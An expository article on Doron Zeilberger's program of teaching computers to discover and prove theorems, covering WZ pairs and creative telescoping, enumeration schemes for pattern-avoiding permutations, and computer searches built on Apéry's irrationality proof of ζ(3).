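# Doron Zeilberger's program for teaching computers to discover and prove theorems

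## Proving identities by computer, 1990 to 1998

Doron Zeilberger, born in Haifa in 1950, is a combinatorialist, a mathematician who studies counting problems and the formulas that answer them. According to his *Curriculum Vitae of Doron Zeilberger* (2026), he took his doctorate at the Weizmann Institute in Israel in 1976, taught at Temple University in Philadelphia from 1990 and has been at Rutgers University in New Jersey since 2001. He lists his computer as a co-author, and on some papers as the only author, under the name Shalosh B. Ekhad. Ekhad was credited with 18 articles by the time of a lecture that Zeilberger published as *WZ Theory, Chapter II* (1998).

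Since about 1990 Zeilberger has pursued the single aim of writing human ideas as programs, each of which a computer can apply to a whole class of problems to find theorems as well as proofs. Arithmetic is the oldest example. One can prove 3 × 3 = 9 from the definition of 3 and the laws of addition, but nobody bothers, because the schoolbook procedure for multiplication settles every such statement. Petkovšek, Wilf and Zeilberger (1997) make this comparison in *A=B*, the textbook of this early work, and explain why the class must be limited. Richardson proved in 1968 that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary expression equals zero, even if the expression contains only rational numbers, π, ln 2, a variable, and the sine, exponential and absolute-value functions.

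Zeilberger's first target was sums of binomial coefficients. The binomial coefficient C(n,k) = n!/(k!(n−k)!) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n, and a typical identity is that C(n,k) summed over all k equals 2^n. Mathematicians used to prove such identities one at a time, often with a special trick. In a 1968 textbook, the computer scientist Donald Knuth included an exercise to write programs that simplify these sums. He rated its difficulty at 50, and Brouwer (2002) pointed out in *Automatic summation using Zeilberger-Wilf theory* that Fermat's Last Theorem had the same rating.

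### What counts as an answer

Suppose a counting problem leads to a sum f(n). Ideally, the sum has a closed formula, which Petkovšek and colleagues define as a linear combination of a fixed number of hypergeometric terms. A hypergeometric term is an expression t(n) whose ratio t(n+1)/t(n) is a rational function of n, that is, a quotient of two polynomials. Examples include 2^n, n! and C(2n,n).

Many sums have no closed formula. The sum of the cubes of C(n,k) over k is one of them. It does satisfy a recurrence, a rule that gives each term from earlier terms:

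(n+2)² f(n+2) = (7n² + 21n + 16) f(n+1) + 8(n+1)² f(n)

Starting from f(0) = 1 and f(1) = 2, the recurrence gives 10, then 56, and so on. Zeilberger (1991), in *The Method of Creative Telescoping*, pointed out that computing the first N values takes on the order of N steps with such a recurrence, compared with N² steps from the sum itself.

The loosest standard is the Wilfian formula, which is any algorithm that computes the nth term in time bounded by a polynomial in n. It is named after Herbert Wilf of the University of Pennsylvania, Zeilberger's long-time collaborator. Every closed formula obeys a recurrence of the kind above, and every such recurrence is a Wilfian formula, but neither converse is true. A program that counts the objects one by one usually fails the standard, because their number tends to grow exponentially.

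### Guess and prove

Much of Zeilberger's work follows a pattern called guess and prove. The first step is to compute many cases and fit them to a formula of a type chosen in advance, called the *ansatz*. The second is to prove the formula by a finite or mechanical check.

Take the sum of the first n cubes. The ansatz is a polynomial in n of degree 4, and theory backs it, since summing a polynomial of degree d always gives a polynomial of degree d+1. For n = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 the sums are 0, 1, 9, 36 and 100. Exactly one polynomial of degree at most 4 passes through five given points, and a computer finds it by solving linear equations. It is (n(n+1)/2)². The true sum is also a polynomial of degree 4 through the same points, so the two agree for every n, and the five cases amount to a full proof. A reader who distrusts the claim about the degree can call the formula p(n) and check that p(0) =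 0 and that

p(n) − p(n−1) = (n²/4)((n+1)² − (n−1)²) = n³.

The same reasoning applies to geometry. Petkovšek and colleagues prove that the three angle bisectors of any triangle meet in one point by checking 64 triangles, with two of the angles varying independently over 10°, 20° and so on up to 80°. This is enough because the coordinates of the points where the bisectors cross are rational functions of degree at most 7 in the tangents of two half-angles, and such functions must be identical if they agree on an eight-by-eight grid.

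In principle, a computer can also prove identities for sums of binomial coefficients by checking cases, because one can compute how many cases suffice for each identity. The known bounds were extremely large. Even after Lily Yen had cut them drastically for a related family of identities, one classical example still needed 2,358 cases. Zeilberger proposed semi-rigorous proof in response to the amount of computation that certainty can require. Binomial sums needed a faster check.

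### The WZ method

Wilf and Zeilberger published the WZ method in 1990. It proves identities of the form "t(n,k), summed over k, equals r(n)". The only part of the proof that changes from one identity to the next is a rational function R(n,k), called the certificate.

1. Divide by the right-hand side. With F(n,k) = t(n,k)/r(n), the claim becomes that F(n,k), summed over k, equals 1 for every n.
2. Multiply by the certificate to get a second function, G(n,k) = R(n,k)F(n,k).
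3. Check that F(n+1,k) − F(n,k) equals G(n,k+1) − G(n,k) for all n and k. Dividing through by F(n,k) cancels the factorials and leaves an equation between rational functions, which is routine algebra.
4. Sum both sides over all k. On the right each value of G occurs once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum "telescopes" to zero as long as G vanishes for k far from the origin. The total of F(n,k) over k is therefore the same for n+1 as for n.
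5. Check that the total is 1 at n = 0.

For the identity with 2^n on the right, F(n,k) = C(n,k)/2^n and the certificate is R(n,k) = −k/(2(n−k+1)). Multiplying the two gives

G(n,k) = −C(n,k−1)/2^(n+1).

(At k = n+1 the certificate has a zero denominator, and one takes G from this simplified form.) The equation in step 3 then reads

C(n+1,k)/2^(n+1) − C(n,k)/2^n = −C(n,k)/2^(n+1) + C(n,k−1)/2^(n+1).

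Multiply by 2^(n+1) and collect terms, and what remains is C(n+1,k) = C(n,k) + C(n,k−1), Pascal's rule for building his triangle. At n = 0 the only nonzero term is C(0,0) = 1, so the total is 1, and the identity holds for all n. The cancellation is easy to watch at n = 2:

| k | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F(3,k) − F(2,k) | −1/8 | −1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| G(2,k) | 0 | −1/8 | −2/8 | −1/8 |
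| G(2,k+1) | −1/8 | −2/8 | −1/8 | 0 |

The last row minus the row above it gives the first row, and the first row adds up to zero.

F and G appear nearly symmetrically in the equation, so one can also sum it over n instead of k. Under mild conditions this produces a second identity, called the companion of the first. For example, the sum of C(n,k)² over k equals C(2n,n), and the certificate for this identity also yields a companion. In the companion's simplest case, the sum of (3n+1)/((2n+1)C(2n,n)) over n from 0 to infinity equals 2. Petkovšek and colleagues could not reduce the general companion directly to any identity in the standard lists. Mathematicians can thus use the method to discover theorems as well as check them, though many of the companions are messy. In 1998 the American Mathematical Society gave Wilf and Zeilberger its Steele Prize for seminal contributions to research.

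### Finding the certificate

A WZ certificate is easy to check but hard to guess, and the tool for finding one was an algorithm that Bill Gosper, a programmer and mathematician, had published in 1978. Given a hypergeometric term t(k), Gosper's algorithm finds a hypergeometric term z(k) with z(k+1) − z(k) = t(k), the discrete analogue of an antiderivative, or proves that none exists. It reduces the problem to an equation for one unknown polynomial, bounds the degree of that polynomial, writes it with undetermined coefficients and solves the resulting linear equations. To find a WZ certificate, one treats n as fixed and applies the algorithm to the difference F(n+1,k) − F(n,k). If the algorithm succeeds, its output is G, and the certificate R is G/F.

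Gosper had conjectured many "strange" identities that he could not prove, and this trick would have proved them. Zeilberger thought that Gosper missed it because there was no obvious reason to expect a suitable G to exist. But Zeilberger had been working with Joseph Bernstein's theory of holonomic systems, which concerns functions that satisfy enough independent linear equations, and he knew from it that some recurrence and some G always exist for sums of this kind.

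The recurrence may have to be longer than the WZ equation allows. Creative telescoping, also known as Zeilberger's algorithm, therefore looks for polynomials a₀(n), a₁(n), …, a_J(n), not all zero, and a function G such that

a₀(n)F(n,k) + a₁(n)F(n+1,k) + … + a_J(n)F(n+J,k) = G(n,k+1) − G(n,k).

Summing over k removes the right-hand side and leaves a recurrence for f(n). The unknown coefficients a₀, …, a_J enter the polynomial equation in Gosper's algorithm only linearly, so a single system of linear equations determines both them and the unknown polynomial. If the system has no solution for one value of J, the program tries the next.

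The sum of the squares of C(n,k) shows the procedure at work, this time with no right-hand side given. With J = 1, the equation for the unknown polynomial b(k) is

(n−k+1)² b(k+1) − k² b(k) = a₀(n−k+1)² + a₁(n+1)².

The degree bound is 1, so b(k) = α + βk. Matching powers of k gives three linear equations in the four unknowns a₀, a₁, α and β. One solution is a₀ = −2(2n+1), a₁ = n+1, α = −3(n+1), β = 2. Hence (n+1)f(n+1) = 2(2n+1)f(n). Since f(0) = 1, this recurrence gives f(n) = C(2n,n).

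The method always succeeds when the summand is a *proper hypergeometric term*, meaning a polynomial in n and k, times a power x^k, times a quotient of products of factorials of the form (an+bk+c)!, where a and b are specific integers. The proof goes back to Sister Mary Celine Fasenmyer's 1945 dissertation and works by counting equations and unknowns. One looks for a linear relation among the shifted values F(n−j,k−i), for i up to I and j up to J, with coefficients that do not involve k. There are (I+1)(J+1) unknown coefficients. Clearing denominators turns the relation into a polynomial in k, and each of its coefficients must vanish, which gives one equation per coefficient. The number of equations grows only in proportion to I and J, while the number of unknowns grows like their product, so for large enough I and J there is a nonzero solution. Rearranging it gives the telescoping form. For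 C(n,k), Pascal's rule is such a relation. Zeilberger (1990), in *Three Recitations on Holonomic Systems and Hypergeometric Series*, derived it by eliminating k from two formulas, which give the factors by which C(n,k) changes when n increases by 1 and when k does.

The shorter WZ equation has no such guarantee, but Marko Petkovšek and colleagues report that it worked for all but a handful of the hundreds of identities on which they and others had tried it. One exception is the sum over k of C(3k+1,k)C(3n−3k,n−k)/(3k+1), which equals C(3n+1,n). Creative telescoping returns a recurrence linking three successive values of this sum, although two would be enough, so there is no WZ certificate. The identity can still be proved because C(3n+1,n) satisfies the longer recurrence and has the right values at n = 0 and n = 1. When the right-hand side is unknown, an algorithm called Hyper, from Petkovšek's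 1991 doctoral thesis, either finds all the closed formulas that satisfy a recurrence or proves that there are none. *A=B* uses Hyper to show that the sum of the cubes of C(n,k) has no closed formula.

### EKHAD in use

Zeilberger put his algorithms into EKHAD, a package for the computer algebra system Maple, and Maple itself now includes versions of them. The command `ct` takes a summand and the order of the recurrence to look for. For C(n,k) and order 1, it returns N − 2 and k/(k−n−1). N stands for replacing n by n+1, so the first output means f(n+1) − 2f(n) = 0, where f(n) is the sum of C(n,k) over k. The second is the certificate. The command `zeil` tries one order after another, up to 6 unless the user sets another limit.

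Brouwer, a mathematician at Eindhoven, gave `zeil` the summand (−1)^k C(2n,k)³. `zeil` returned a recurrence equivalent to f(n+1) = −3(3n+1)(3n+2)f(n)/(n+1)² and a certificate whose numerator is several lines long. The recurrence gives the sum as (−1)^n (3n)!/(n!)³. One more Maple command substituted the certificate into the telescoping equation and printed 0, which completes the proof. Checking the certificate takes only algebra, so readers don't need to trust the search that produced it.

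The package also settled research questions. Roger Apéry's proof that the number ζ(3) = 1 + 1/2³ + 1/3³ + … is irrational depends on a recurrence for the sum of C(n,k)²C(n+k,k)². The number theorists Henri Cohen and Alfred van der Poorten had tried for two months to prove this recurrence, and Zeilberger's program proved it in seconds. Later, Scott Ahlgren and Ken Ono reduced a conjecture of Frits Beukers about the same numbers to an identity for binomial coefficients, which they could not prove and sent to Zeilberger. Ekhad proved it in a few seconds and became a co-author of the article.

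In *How to do Monthly problems with your computer*, Nemes, Petkovšek and colleagues tested the software more broadly, on 27 problems about sums and recurrences from the *American Mathematical Monthly*. The software solved many of them unaided. Others needed a person to prepare the input, for instance by splitting a sum that contained k/2 rounded down into its even and odd terms. One double sum was solved only after Peter Paule noticed a special relation among the coefficients of the recurrence. The choice of problems favoured the method, so the test is better evidence of how much help the software needs than of how often it applies. Nemes and colleagues also give an identity, conjectured by Borwein and Bradley, that looks suitable for the method but is not, because its summand, when written as factorials, has the square root of −1 where the theorem requires an integer.

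Petkovšek and colleagues see a drawback to this speed. EKHAD routinely proves Mehler's formula, a classical identity about Hermite polynomials. No program could do so in the late 1970s, when Dominique Foata's search for a combinatorial proof led to a new theory of special functions. They consider it lucky that the computer proof came later, because it might have kept Foata from looking for his.

For each of these proofs, people had chosen the class of sums and the ansatz, which was a linear recurrence with polynomial coefficients together with a G that is a rational function times F. Proving Selberg's integral, a formula involving r variables, for every r also took human work. Zeilberger reported in 1998 that Ekhad could prove it for r = 1, 2, 3 and 4, each as a separate theorem. Wilf and Zeilberger then read the four proofs, saw the common pattern and wrote down the proof for every r. Zeilberger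 called that step trivial but human, and expected programs to take it over within ten years. Some counting problems, including many about permutations, have no summand to type in, so somebody must first invent a form of answer for the machine to look for.

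## Enumeration schemes for permutations, 1998 to 2025

A permutation of length n is an ordering of the numbers 1 to n. It contains a shorter permutation, called a *pattern*, if some of its entries, read from left to right, have the same relative order as the pattern. For instance, 41257368 contains 312 because its entries 4, 1 and 3 come in the order largest, smallest, middle. It avoids 321 because no three of its entries decrease from left to right. The problem is to count the permutations of length n that avoid a given pattern or set of patterns.

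*Combinatorial Exploration* (Albert, Claesson and colleagues, 2022) traces the subject to another exercise by Knuth. He asked readers to prove that a stack, a pile from which one can take only the top item, can sort exactly the permutations that avoid 231, and to count them. The number of such permutations of length n is the nth Catalan number, C(2n,n)/(n+1). The count is the same for all six patterns of length 3, but permutations that avoid a longer pattern are much harder to count.

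In May 1998 Zeilberger's *Enumeration Schemes and, More Importantly, Their Automatic Generation* described a program that searches for a Wilfian formula given only the forbidden patterns. The program splits the permutations into groups by the relative order of their first few entries, the prefix. Within each group it looks for an entry it can delete and put back without ever creating a forbidden pattern. Deleting an entry never creates one, because the remaining entries, renumbered from 1 to n−1, cannot contain a pattern that the whole permutation avoided. If putting the entry back never creates one either, the group has exactly as many members as some group of shorter permutations, which gives a recurrence.

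The easiest case has no forbidden patterns. Any of the n possible first entries can then be put back, so there are n times as many permutations of length n as of length n−1. Levi ben Gerson proved this rule in 1321.

### The pattern 123

Let a(n;i) be the number of permutations of length n that start with i and avoid 123. The second entry is either smaller or larger than i.

If the second entry is a number h smaller than the first entry i, the prefix has the pattern 21. In this case, deleting i leaves a shorter permutation that avoids 123, and putting i back cannot create a 123. Since i comes first, any 123 containing it would consist of i and two later, larger entries. Neither could be h, which is smaller than i, so both would come after h and be larger than it. Then h and those two entries would already form a 123 in the shorter permutation, which contains none. There are therefore a(n−1;h)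 permutations of this kind.

Now suppose that the second entry j is larger than i, so that the prefix has the pattern 12. Then j must be n, because otherwise n would come later and i, j and n would form a 123. Deleting n leaves a 123-avoiding permutation of length n−1 that starts with i. Conversely, inserting n in second place in any such permutation cannot create a 123, because n could only be the 3 and only one entry precedes it. There are therefore a(n−1;i) permutations of this kind.

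Adding up the cases gives

a(n;i) = a(n−1;1) + a(n−1;2) + … + a(n−1;i).

For i = n no larger second entry exists, so one sets a(n−1;n) = 0. Starting from a(1;1) = 1, the recurrence fills in a table row by row:

| n | a(n;1) | a(n;2) | a(n;3) | a(n;4) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | | | | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | | | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | | 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 14 |

The sums are the Catalan numbers. In this case the recurrence has an explicit solution, a(n;i) = C(n+i−2,n−1) − C(n+i−2,n), but a computer can calculate the numbers without it.

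### The automatic search

Zeilberger implemented the search in a Maple package called WILF. The user enters a set of patterns and a maximum depth, which limits the length of the prefixes.

1. Start with the empty prefix, whose only extension is the prefix 1. The prefix 1 has the extensions 12 and 21.
2. For each prefix, find the forced relations. These are conditions that every permutation in the group must satisfy, such as "the second entry is n" or "these two entries are consecutive numbers".
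3. Test each entry of the prefix. List every way in which it could take part in a forbidden pattern, and try to deduce from each that another forbidden pattern exists without it. If this works every time, the entry can be deleted and put back, and the prefix is *reducible*.
4. If no entry passes, the prefix is *expandable*. Replace a prefix of length k by its k+1 extensions of length k+1, and test those.
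5. Stop when only reducible prefixes remain. The resulting set of rules is an enumeration scheme. If a prefix grows beyond the maximum depth, give up and return 0.

For 123 the search ends at depth 2. A longer example from the same article has the forbidden patterns 1234, 1324 and 1243 and the prefix 2413. The second entry must be n, because otherwise n would come after the prefix and form a 1324 with the first, second and fourth entries. The first entry could still take part in a forbidden pattern in six ways, one for each of the three patterns with or without the fourth entry. In all six, the smaller third entry can replace the first. The first entry can therefore be deleted, which leaves a permutation of length n−1 with the prefix 312.

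Each scheme from WILF comes with a proof. Zeilberger had earlier written a package called HERB, which tested by direct counting whether an entry could go back safely for small n, and then assumed the same for all n. HERB produced guesses without proofs, but it helped him develop WILF.

Nothing guarantees that a finite scheme exists. In Zeilberger's experience, most sets of patterns have none, or have one so deep that the running time, though polynomial, would be almost as bad as exponential. He did not mind the lack of a guarantee, remarking that work certain to succeed is "not research, but doing chores", but he called the success rate "somewhat disappointing". The program had reproduced the classical cases and found a few new ones, but failed on most of the patterns he tried.

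He compared the result to the Wright brothers' first flight, because he was less interested in permutations than in illustrating how he expected mathematicians to do much of their research, "if not all" of it, within a few years. A person would have an idea and teach it to a computer, which would then do research with it. He was sure that a later version of the program would beat the human experts at counting permutations, and he likened those experts to the chess champion Garry Kasparov.

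### Gap vectors

Vatter made the first big improvement in 2005 in *Enumeration Schemes for Restricted Permutations*, written at Rutgers. He found that the forced relations in WILF were too crude. In his example, restated for prefixes, the forbidden patterns are 1423 and 1432. If a permutation avoiding both patterns starts with i and then a larger number j, at most one number can lie between i and j in size, because two such numbers would come later and form a 1423 or a 1432 with i and j. WILF could express "no number lies between i and j" but not "at most one". Without that condition, neither entry of the prefix 12 passes the test, and the same problem recurs in longer and longer prefixes, so the search never ends.

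Vatter replaced the forced relations with *gap vectors*, which set limits on how many of the remaining numbers can fall into each gap below, between and above the entries of the prefix. With the limit of one in place, j can be deleted. On its return it could play the 4 only if two numbers lay between i and j, and if it played the 1, then i could stand in for it. The second entry is therefore i+1 or i+2, and in either case a(n−1;i) permutations remain. The prefix 21 works as it did for 123, so

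a(n;i) = a(n−1;1) + … + a(n−1;i−1) + c·a(n−1;i),

where c is 2 in general, 1 if i = n−1 and 0 if i = n. The rows are 1; 1,1; 2,2,2; 4,6,6,6. Their sums 1, 2, 6 and 22 are the large Schröder numbers, another standard counting sequence.

He also replaced the logical deductions with a finite count. If putting an entry back creates a forbidden pattern of length m in some permutation, it also does so in the smaller permutation formed by the prefix and one occurrence of the pattern. This smaller permutation has at most m−1 entries outside the prefix, because the occurrence includes the reinserted entry, which belongs to the prefix. So it is enough to compare the number of permutations before and after deletion for all gap vectors that add up to at most m−1. For the pattern 132 and the prefix 12, ten comparisons give a full proof, just as five cases proved the formula for sums of cubes.

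Vatter's package WILFPLUS carries out the whole procedure. Kremer had shown that, apart from mirror images and other symmetries, the large Schröder numbers count ten classes defined by two patterns of length 4. Vatter found finite schemes for seven of them. He proved that one of the others, the permutations avoiding 2413 and 3142, has no finite scheme even with gap vectors, and that taking a mirror image does not help. This class has a simple structure, since all its members can be built by repeatedly placing smaller ones side by side, with one block entirely above the other. Schemes fail here because they use only one end of the permutation.

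Finite schemes also give less information than an explicit formula. Zeilberger had hoped they could be used to decide whether two sets of patterns always have the same counts. Vatter left open whether any algorithm can decide this from two finite schemes.

### Further extensions

Zeilberger translated gap vectors back into his own notation and wrote a faster package, VATTER, which he called a "modest improvement" on Vatter's "major improvement" (Zeilberger 2006). In 2013 he adapted it to test a theorem of Albert, Ruškuc and Vatter. They had proved that if one forbids 321 and any further patterns, the counts obey a recurrence with constant coefficients, apart from trivial exceptions at the start. Zeilberger wrote that he did not completely trust human reasoning, and published computer evidence for the result.

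His student Lara Pudwell extended the schemes to words with repeated letters and to barred patterns. A permutation avoids a barred pattern if every occurrence of a certain smaller pattern in it is part of an occurrence of a larger one. With a bar over the 1 in 132, for example, every decreasing pair must have a smaller number somewhere in front of it. Such conditions arise in practice, for instance in describing the permutations that two passes through a stack can sort. Pudwell (2010), in *Enumeration Schemes for Permutations Avoiding Barred Patterns*, reported how often her package bVATTER found a scheme, counting patterns that are symmetric to one another as one class:

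| Forbidden pattern | Classes with a scheme | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One of length 4, no bars | 2 of 7 | 29% |
| One of length 4, one bar | 12 of 16 | 75% |
| One of length 5, one bar | 15 of 89 | 17% |
| One of length 5, two bars | 136 of 172 | 79% |

For sets of two or three patterns of length 3, with or without bars, the success rate was at least 90%. The high rates partly reflect easy cases, since 150 of the 172 classes with two bars reduce to avoiding an ordinary pattern of length 3. A failure may only mean that the program didn't search deep enough to find the scheme. The successes included recurrences for several sequences that nobody had published before.

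In 2011 Baxter, Nakamura and Zeilberger studied consecutive patterns, whose entries must be adjacent in the permutation. They described and automated two complementary ways of counting the permutations that avoid such patterns.

Biers-Ariel's *Flexible Schemes for Pattern-Avoiding Permutations* (2019) extended enumeration schemes to every class of permutations with a regular insertion encoding, and to many others. The insertion encoding is an alternative method that builds a permutation by inserting 1, 2, 3 and so on into open slots and records each step as a letter. The encoding is *regular* if a finite-state machine can recognise the resulting words, in which case counting the permutations is routine. Vatter had shown that one such class, the permutations avoiding 1234 and 4231, has no finite scheme of the earlier kind.

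The most recent extension counts parking functions. Each of n cars entering a one-way street with n spots drives to its preferred spot and, if that spot is taken, parks in the next free one. A list of preferences is a parking function if every car finds a spot, and the order in which the cars end up along the street is its parking permutation. The number of parking functions that lead to a given permutation is a product with one factor per entry. Each factor is the length of the longest unbroken run that ends at that entry and contains nothing larger. For 23154 the factors are 1, 2, 1, 4 and 1, so eight parking functions lead to it. For n = 3, the five permutations that avoid 123 account for 2+3+2+2+1 = 10 of the 16 parking functions.

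Each factor depends only on the entries to its left, so removing the last entry leaves the other factors unchanged. This makes it convenient to work from the end of the permutation. In June 2025, Zeilberger adapted VATTER from prefixes to suffixes in *VATTERsuf.txt*. In *A Parking Function Analog of the Schröder Numbers*, Martinez and Zeilberger (2026) then used suffix schemes to find a polynomial-time recurrence for the parking functions whose permutations avoid 1234 and 2134. The extension is not yet automatic, because a person still has to work out and prove which pairs of final entries and final factors can occur.

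### Combinatorial Exploration

Albert, Bean, Claesson, Nadeau, Pantone and Ulfarsson built a more general search, which can cut up a permutation anywhere and not only at one end. For example, it can cut a permutation that avoids the pattern 132 at its largest entry, n. Every entry to the left of n must be larger than every entry to the right. Otherwise a smaller entry on the left, then n, then a larger entry on the right would form a 132. The two sides must also avoid 132, but they can be chosen independently. A nonempty 132-avoiding permutation therefore consists of two shorter ones with n between them, and the search doesn't need to break down any other sets. If a(n) is the number of 132-avoiding permutations of length n, then a(4) = a(0)a(3) + a(1)a(2) + a(2)a(1) + a(3)a(0) = 5 + 2 + 2 + 5 = 14.

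The program keeps a queue of sets it has not yet explained, as *Enumerating Pattern-Avoiding Involutions using Combinatorial Exploration* (2026) describes. It applies a small stock of human-supplied strategies to each set and adds any new, simpler sets to the queue. It succeeds once it has combined the strategies into a collection of rules in which every set is either already known or has a rule of its own.

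Albert and colleagues report that their program covers many more classes than the schemes did. It handles six of the seven classes that avoid one pattern of length 4, compared with two in Pudwell's test. It also handles all 56 classes that avoid two such patterns, including the three Schröder classes that WILFPLUS had failed on, and all 317 that avoid three. For sets of four or more patterns of length 4, it reproduces results that had taken Mansour and his collaborators hundreds of pages. In 53 of the 56 cases with two patterns, the rules lead to an algebraic equation for the generating function, the power series whose coefficients are the counts. For the other three, they provide only a polynomial-time algorithm, which is still a Wilfian formula.

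In 2005 Vatter asked for a single method that would cover finite schemes, regular insertion encodings and a third technique, which breaks permutations into blocks. Albert and colleagues say that their method covers Zeilberger's schemes and both of the other techniques. They are less sure about flexible schemes, and think only that their method might be stronger. They do not go as far as Zeilberger's forecast, because they believe that no algorithm can fully replace human creativity. They recommend their method for counts that a mathematician needs on the way to a more important theorem.

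### The pattern 1324

Combinatorial Exploration could not handle one class of length 4, the permutations that avoid 1324. Mathematicians had counted the other six by the end of the 1990s. *Using functional equations to enumerate 1324-avoiding permutations* (2013) recounts that Marinov and Radoičić had computed the numbers up to n = 20. By 2022, the first fifty terms were known. The generating function is still unknown. Albert and colleagues were optimistic that strategies they had not yet programmed would bring progress.

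Even the growth rate of Av(1324), the limit of the nth root of the count, is unknown. Arratia had conjectured that the growth rate for any pattern of length 4 is at most 9. A different group led by Albert disproved this by approximating the class with regular insertion encodings, which gave a lower bound of 9.35. In 2020 Bevan, Brignall, Elvey Price and Pantone proved that the rate lies between 10.271 and 13.5. In August 2026 *A new lower bound for the growth rate of Av(1324)* addressed the lower end of this range.

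A conjecture by Claesson, Jelínek and Steingrímsson would reduce the upper bound to about 13.002. The conjecture is that, for any fixed k, the number of 1324-avoiding permutations of length n with exactly k inversions never falls as n increases. An inversion is a pair of entries with the larger one first. Meng (2026) notes that Linusson and Verkama have proved this for k up to 2n−7, but a permutation of length n can have up to n(n−1)/2 inversions.

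## Computerized deconstruction of human proofs, 2002 to 2022

The WZ method and enumeration schemes each began with a new idea that Zeilberger or a collaborator then programmed. Published proofs contain many more ideas that no one has tried on other problems. In *Computerized Deconstruction*, written in June 2002 and published the next year, Zeilberger (2002) proposed programming these ideas too. The programmer keeps the strategy of a human proof, replaces its specific details with parameters, and has the computer search for other parameter values for which the strategy still works.

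Zeilberger credited the approach to "two of my favorite Frenchmen", the philosopher Jacques Derrida and the mathematician Roger Apéry. Derrida's deconstruction is a way of taking texts apart, and Zeilberger was sure that his own kind of deconstruction would become as influential. Apéry announced in 1978 that he could prove ζ(3) irrational, and his proof was Zeilberger's main model.

### Apéry's proof

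A number x is irrational if it is not a fraction of whole numbers. One way to prove that x is irrational is to find fractions p/q that make qx − p as close to zero as we like, but never equal to zero. This would be impossible if x were a fraction r/s, because qx − p would then equal (qr − ps)/s, which is either zero or at least 1/s in size.

Apéry's fractions for ζ(3) = 1.2020569… come from a recurrence:

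(n+1)³ u(n+1) − (2n+1)(17n² + 17n + 5) u(n) + n³ u(n−1) = 0

The numerators a(n) start with 0 and 6, and the denominators b(n) with 1 and 5. For n = 1 the recurrence is 8u(2) = 117u(1) − u(0), so a(2) = 351/4 and b(2) = 73.

| n | a(n) | b(n) | a(n)/b(n) | Distance from ζ(3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 6 | 5 | 1.2 | 0.0021 |
| 2 | 351/4 | 73 | 1.2020548 | 0.0000021 |
| 3 | 62531/36 | 1445 | 1.2020569012 | 0.0000000020 |

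For large n, dividing the recurrence by n³ leaves roughly u(n+1) − 34u(n) + u(n−1) = 0. Solutions of this recurrence grow or shrink at each step by factors given by the roots of x² − 34x + 1, which are 17 + 12√2 ≈ 33.97 and 17 − 12√2 ≈ 0.0294. Both a(n) and b(n) grow by a factor of about 33.97 per step, while the error b(n)ζ(3) − a(n) shrinks by a factor of about 0.0294.

The argument requires whole numbers, and a(n) usually isn't one. Let L(n) be the least common multiple of 1, 2, …, n. Multiplying a(n) by 2L(n)³ clears its denominator. By the prime number theorem, L(n) grows by a factor of about e per step on average, so L(n)³ grows by a factor of about e³ ≈ 20.1. With p = 2L(n)³a(n) and q = 2L(n)³b(n), the number qζ(3) − p therefore changes by a factor of about 20.1 × 0.0294 ≈ 0.59 per step, which is below 1, so it tends to zero. It never equals zero, because the recurrence implies that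 a(n)/b(n) exceeds the previous fraction by exactly 6/(n³b(n)b(n−1)), so the fractions keep rising towards ζ(3) without reaching it. Therefore ζ(3) is irrational.

The margin is small: if clearing denominators had contributed a factor of e⁴ instead of e³, the product would have been about 1.6. When the product is above 1, the fractions cannot be used to prove the constant irrational, though it may well be. They still converge exponentially fast, so one can use them to compute the constant. The number theorist Wadim Zudilin found such a recurrence for Catalan's constant, 1 − 1/3² + 1/5² − 1/7² + …, but its fractions were not good enough to prove the constant irrational.

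A successful case also gives a bound on the irrationality measure, which measures how closely fractions can approximate a number relative to the size of their denominators. The measure is the smallest exponent μ such that, for every ν greater than μ, |x − p/q| > 1/q^ν for all fractions with large enough q. Every irrational number has a measure of at least 2, and almost all have exactly 2. If the fractions in a proof satisfy |x − p/q| ≤ C/q^(1+δ) for some constant C and positive δ, the measure is at most 1 + 1/δ. For ζ(3), q grows by a factor of about 682 per step, and δ = log(1/0.59)/log(682) ≈ 0.08.

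Dougherty-Bliss, Koutschan and Zeilberger (2021) give the growth rates for three classical constants in *Tweaking the Beukers Integrals In Search of More Miraculous Irrationality Proofs*. The products below follow from these rates.

| Constant | Error shrinks by | Clearing denominators costs | Product | δ | Measure at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| log 2 | 0.172 | e ≈ 2.72 | 0.47 | 0.276 | 4.62 |
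| ζ(2) = π²/6 | 0.090 | e² ≈ 7.39 | 0.67 | 0.092 | 11.85 |
| ζ(3) | 0.029 | e³ ≈ 20.1 | 0.59 | 0.081 | 13.42 |

### The parts that can change

Apéry also had explicit formulas for his two sequences. The denominator b(n) is the sum over k of C(n,k)²C(n+k,k)². The numerator a(n) is the same sum with each term multiplied by a number c(n,k) that approximates ζ(3):

c(n,k) = Σ 1/m³ (m from 1 to n) + Σ (−1)^(m−1)/(2m³C(n,m)C(n+m,m)) (m from 1 to k).

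So a(n)/b(n) is a weighted average of the approximations c(n,k). For n = 1, the approximations are 1 and 5/4, with weights 1 and 4, and their weighted average is 6/5.

The numbers c(n,k) come from a WZ pair, two functions F and G that satisfy the WZ equation. When k increases by 1, c(n,k) changes by F(n,k), and when n increases by 1, it changes by G(n,k). The equation guarantees that taking these two steps in either order gives the same result. Apéry's proof therefore has two replaceable parts, the WZ pair and the weights.

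Dougherty-Bliss and Zeilberger's Maple package *AperyWZnew.txt* (2021), which extends one from *Computerized Deconstruction*, takes these as inputs. The new package uses creative telescoping to find a recurrence that both the numerators and the denominators satisfy. It then computes, say, 1,000 terms and returns the smallest δ among the last few. Given Apéry's weights and the WZ pair for ζ(3), it reconstructs his proof in seconds.

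An earlier theorem of Zeilberger's guarantees that the recurrence exists for any proper hypergeometric weights, but δ may not be positive. In *Experimenting with Apéry Limits and WZ pairs*, Dougherty-Bliss and Zeilberger (2021) tried pairs derived from the classical Vandermonde–Chu identity, with small fractions as parameters. None of them led to an irrationality proof. Other searches produced positive values of δ, but mostly for constants long known to be irrational. One search found an infinite family of roots of cubic equations with unusually good bounds on their irrationality measures. The number theorist Paul Voutier then pointed out that these bounds followed from known theorems.

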